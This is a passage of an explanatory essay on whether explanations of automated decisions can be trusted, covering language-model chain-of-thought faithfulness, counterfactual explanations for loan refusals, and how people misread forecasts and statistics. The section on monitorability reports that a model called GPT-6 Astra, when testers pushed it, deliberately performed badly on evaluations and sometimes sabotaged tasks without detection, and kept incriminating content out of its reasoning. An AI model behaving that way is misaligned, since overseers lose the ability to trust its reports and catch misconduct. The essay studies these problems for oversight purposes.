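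Asking models to disclose more doesn't solve the problem. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, found that 11 models mentioned a hint in 20.7 percent of trials, and in 21.8 percent when told that someone was monitoring their reasoning. When asked afterwards, they said in 99.4 percent of cases that they had noticed it. These figures don't show that the models saw the hints and chose not to report them, as Mehta concludes, because the 20.7 percent covers every trial, including those in which the hint had no effect and there was nothing to disclose. A model that is asked about a hint can also find it by rereading the question. When Mehta instructed models to look for hints, they reported every one, but they also reported hints in 68.2 percent of questions that had none. Like the shoppers, they could give an account of what had influenced them whether or not it was true.

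### Explanations that leave something out

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that researchers have confused unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. No short text could mention everything that affects a model's answer. When a model's reasoning didn't mention a hint, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. The answer often changed, in up to 60 percent of cases for one model, so the written reasoning was affecting the answer even though it left out the hint.

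They also had models answer each question 128 times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one small model had about a 90 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while two other models stayed below 50 percent. Extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention when the hint was a hidden label or a pattern of black squares.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a hint doesn't prove the rest of an explanation false. A doctor who gives three of her ten reasons for an operation hasn't misled anyone if the other seven also support it. But an overseer normally reads only one explanation. If that explanation omits a wrong hint that decided the answer, she doesn't learn what she needed to know.

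Written reasoning is probably most informative on hard problems. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform the task, and that models often keep writing long after settling on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) uses one test of whether a model relies on a step, which is to put a mistake into it and see whether the later steps follow the mistake. If they don't, the model was probably not relying on that step.

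### Reasoning that overseers can still use

An overseer may not need a complete account if she only wants to know whether a model is cheating on a test or sabotaging a task. Researchers call reasoning *monitorable* to the extent that someone reading it can detect such behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that detecting behaviour this way is different from knowing how the model works inside. In one study, a monitor could tell which answers had changed after a hint that appealed to authority, although seven kinds of analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism inside the models. In the other, the researchers found that internal signals about security flaws in computer code influenced the models' output, but a monitor that had the correct answer did no better than always guessing the more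 common verdict.

According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report on whether people can read their models' reasoning, but they define legibility differently. Outsiders therefore have trouble comparing the companies on legibility.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being caught. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's longer report on Astra, which calls the decrease in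 monitorability "substantial".

OpenAI added that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary text, but still concluded that auditors need methods besides reading the chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were more worried about the precedent set by Astra's use of "looped Transformers", a design that passes information through the same layers of a network repeatedly. They feared that other companies would extend the design until people could not read their models' reasoning at all.

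A suspicious line in a model's reasoning is still useful because it gives an overseer something to investigate. A transcript without one is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, particularly if the model can control what it writes.

### A refusal with two true explanations

A faithful explanation can also mislead. Suppose a lender multiplies an applicant's annual income, in thousands of pounds, by her years in her current job, and approves the loan if the result is at least 120. An applicant who earns £30,000 and has been in her job for three years scores 90, so the lender refuses her.

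The lender could write "You needed an income of 40", because 40 × 3 = 120, or "You needed 4 years in your job", because 30 × 4 = 120. Both sentences are true, but each suggests that the lender has a minimum for that one factor and that she fell short of it. The table shows what a reader who drew that conclusion would predict for four other applicants. The last column is for a reader who saw both sentences and concluded that meeting either minimum was enough.

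| Income, years | Lender's decision | Told "income of 40" | Told "4 years" | Told both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 2 | Refuse | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| 25, 5 | Approve | Refuse | Approve | Approve |
| 60, 2 | Approve | Approve | Refuse | Approve |
| 20, 5 | Refuse | Refuse | Approve | Approve |

Each of the three readers is right about two of the four applicants, which is no better than they could expect from guessing. The sentence about income could also harm the applicant. If she moves to a job that pays 40, her years in the job and her score both go back to zero, whereas she would qualify if she stayed in her current job for another year.

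These sentences are *counterfactual explanations*, which tell someone how the facts would have had to differ for the decision to go the other way. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed them for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2018). A program searches for the smallest change that would produce the result the person wanted. One of their measures of the distance between her actual facts x and the altered facts x′ is

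d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is roughly how much people typically differ on feature k. Suppose the lender's customers typically differ by 10 in income and by two years in their jobs. Raising the applicant's income to 40 is then a change of 10/10 = 1, and adding a year is a change of only 1/2, so her letter would mention years. If customers typically differed by half a year, the extra year would count as 2 and her letter would mention income. The lender's rule and her own circumstances are the same in both cases.

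Counterfactual explanations are still attractive because they give people something to aim for without requiring the lender to disclose its model, and because the EU Court of Justice has suggested that such information may be enough. Wachter and colleagues recommended offering several of them, which would at least show this applicant that she had a choice. But she would learn more from one sentence stating the rule: "We multiply your income by your years in your job, and you had 90 but needed 120."

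Lenders had this problem long before machine learning. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, explain that American law has required lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. In an example they discuss from the lawyer Winnie Taylor, a system adds up points for eight factors and an applicant falls one point short. Every factor is a principal reason for the refusal, because a slightly better score on any of them would have changed the result. But official guidance says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, so the lender has to choose which ones to give.

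Taylor also described a real system that gave 39 points to people who had lived at their address for less than six months. The score fell to 30 and then 27 for longer stays, and returned to 39 only after seven and a half years. Someone refused after two years at the same address, with "length of residence" given as the reason, would naturally stay there, but she would need to wait more than five years to score as well as a person who had just moved in.

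### How much detail to give

A neural network's rule can't be stated in a sentence, as the lender's can. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that people can often judge a decision without a full account of how the system works. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that one could predict a chess computer's next move from its electrons or its code, but that it is far easier to treat the computer as a player who wants to win. Similarly, if a council banned tall buildings, residents would learn more from hearing that most members wanted to protect the area's recreational facilities than from scans of the members' brains taken before the vote.

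Zerilli thinks people can often judge a decision from an explanation that is brief, gives reasons in this everyday form and lets them predict what the system would do in other cases. The explanation doesn't have to describe the system's inner workings. His best example is a program that distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. Anyone told this can see that it is a bad reason. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin had trained the program badly on purpose, and tested its explanations on 27 students who had studied machine learning. Ten of them trusted the program before seeing the explanations, and three did afterwards.

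By this standard, the sentence about multiplying passes, but each of the lender's counterfactuals fails as a description of its rule because it gives poor predictions about other applicants. Zerilli accepts that no short explanation will pass when many features matter about equally. He also thinks people need more detail when a reason makes no sense to them. One medical program found that pneumonia patients with asthma recovered unusually well. A doctor who knew only this could not tell whether to rely on it. She would also need to know that hospitals treated such patients more aggressively, so their good recovery is a bad reason to send them home.

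An explanation can predict decisions accurately and still name the wrong cause. Zerilli imagines a program that rates offenders by age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race. An explanation that cited race might predict the ratings accurately, though the program had no information about race. Zerilli considers this explanation misleading but valuable, because it reveals a pattern that matters. However, it would lead an offender whose criminal record contains a mistake to look for the problem in race rather than in the record.

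He also assumes that the systems he discusses are too simple to have deceptive motives. That is reasonable for a credit-scoring program, but given OpenAI's tests of Astra, it would be risky to assume the same of a language model that explains itself.

### What listeners take away

People can misunderstand even a short, faithful explanation. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what such a forecast meant. Meteorologists mean that it will rain on 30 percent of days like tomorrow. New York was the only city where most people chose this meaning. In the European cities, people more often thought it would rain for 30 percent of the time, and others thought it would rain over 30 percent of the area. Both groups wrongly took the forecast to mean that it would certainly rain.

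New Yorkers had seen such forecasts for decades, but that familiarity may not explain the difference. In a national survey that Rebecca Morss, Julie Demuth and Jeffrey Lazo published in 2008, only about one in five Americans chose the meteorologists' meaning. Susan Joslyn and colleagues found in 2009 that fewer people made the mistake when the forecast also gave the chance of no rain.

Replacing numbers with words can lead readers to misjudge probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" for a probability above 90 percent and "very unlikely" for one below 10 percent. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, gave 223 people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. Their answers were too close to 50 percent,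 and varied with their politics and their beliefs about climate change. Someone who takes "very likely" to mean 70 percent allows a 30 percent chance that scientists are wrong, at least three times what the panel meant.

Budescu and colleagues repeated the study with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and published the results in 2014. They found the same pattern, even though participants could consult the panel's table of definitions. Participants came closer to the intended meanings when each sentence included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". So defining a word correctly elsewhere in a report is not enough to ensure that readers understand it as intended.

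### Thinking that one has understood

People who misunderstand an explanation usually don't realise it. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, asked 16 graduate students to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. The students then wrote out how some of them worked, step by step, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, and fell further after a question that tested their understanding. Eleven more studies explored this overconfidence, which the paper calls the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was weaker for facts such as the capitals of countries, perhaps because people find out at once whether they can name one.

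The illusion also affects opinions about policy. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people who had to explain how a policy would work became less sure that they understood it and took more moderate positions. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio tried to replicate this in three experiments, published in 2021. Explaining a policy still lowered people's ratings of their own understanding but did not make their positions more moderate. A council that asked residents to explain a plan in their own words might therefore make them less sure that they understood it, but it shouldn't expect them to stop objecting.

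Good writing can strengthen the illusion. Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues (2017), in *When Science Becomes Too Easy*, had laypeople read real health articles, some written for the public and some for experts. After reading the articles written for the public, they agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their own judgement of them. *The Seduction of Easiness* (2012), an earlier study by Scharrer and other colleagues, found that people who read easier texts were also less inclined to rely on an expert.

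These readers may have been right to agree, since the claims may have been true. But an easy text leaves out the qualifications and rival studies that would show a reader what she can't judge. If the conclusion were wrong, she would be no more likely to notice than before, but she would feel less need to ask anyone. This resembles the over-reliance that appeared when people saw explanations beside a program's advice. A writer can still describe a result simply and also tell readers which parts of the evidence take training to assess.

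### Understanding that people can learn

People who don't understand an explanation sometimes only need the same facts in another form. Suppose that 1 percent of women in a screening program have breast cancer, that the test detects 80 percent of cancers, and that it gives a false alarm to about 10 percent of healthy women. Most people find it hard to say how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. It is easier when the percentages are turned into numbers of women. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 who don't have cancer, 99 also test positive. So 8 of the 107 women with positive results have cancer, or about 7 percent.

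Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer tested 48 doctors on problems like this in 1998. The doctors solved 10 percent of the problems when they used percentages and 46 percent when they used counts. A 2017 review by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs of many such experiments found a smaller effect, from about 4 percent to 24 percent. That is still a large improvement for a change of format, though about three-quarters of the answers were wrong even with counts.

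People can even learn things that nobody has put into words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, studied a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. They compared the positions that followed from its preferred moves with those from moves it had rejected, and looked for directions in the network's internal numbers that separated the two. They treated each direction as a candidate concept, and kept it only if a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples and it seemed to be missing from human play.

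They then worked with four leading grandmasters. The players first tried to solve positions that illustrated a concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions based on the same concept. All four did better on the new positions. With only four players and no comparison group, some of the improvement may have come from practice or luck. The players were also among the best in the world, and it took them hours of work to learn a few ideas.

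Still, the experiment offers a better option than the two the Go master seemed to have, playing badly or making up reasons. The grandmasters learned from examples, much as he had learned his feeling for good positions, so the researchers didn't need a verbal explanation that might not have given the real reasons. A lender could do the same by showing a refused applicant ten other cases and their results, which might teach her the rule better than a paragraph would.

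### Testing whether people have understood

Schut and colleagues also tested the grandmasters' understanding by giving them new problems. Asking them whether they understood would have been a poor test, as Rozenblit and Keil's results with students show. Anyone who explains the same kind of decision many times could test their explanations this way before sending any letters.

The lender should first check that its explanation gives the real reasons for the decision. It can run its program again with the income raised to 40 and see whether the decision changes. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of language models' behaviour in the same way, by changing the input. If a model gives the price as its reason for choosing a restaurant, for example, a tester can double the price and see whether the model still chooses that restaurant.

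The lender could then give different versions of the letter to randomly chosen groups of customers and ask each person to predict its decisions on eight new applicants. It should pick applicants like the four in the table, for whom the likely misunderstandings give wrong answers, because almost any letter would let people predict that someone with an income of 200 and ten years in her job will get a loan. If half of the eight qualify, a person who guesses has only about a 3.5 percent chance of getting at least seven right, so a score of seven or eight is fairly good evidence that she has understood the rule. The lender should send out the version with the most high scores, even if customers say they prefer another.

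Hospitals check whether patients understand instructions by asking them to repeat them in their own words, a method called *teach-back*. This catches some mistakes, but a patient can repeat "take it twice a day with food" without knowing what to do if she misses breakfast. A nurse will find out more by asking her what she would do then.

Decisions made only once are harder to test because there are no other cases to predict, but officials can still try out the wording beforehand. Before a volcanologist announces a 10 percent chance of an eruption this week, her office could ask fifty residents how many eruptions they would expect in ten such weeks, and what they would do if they heard the warning. If many of them think the volcano will certainly erupt but only a tenth of the town is in danger, she can reword the announcement.
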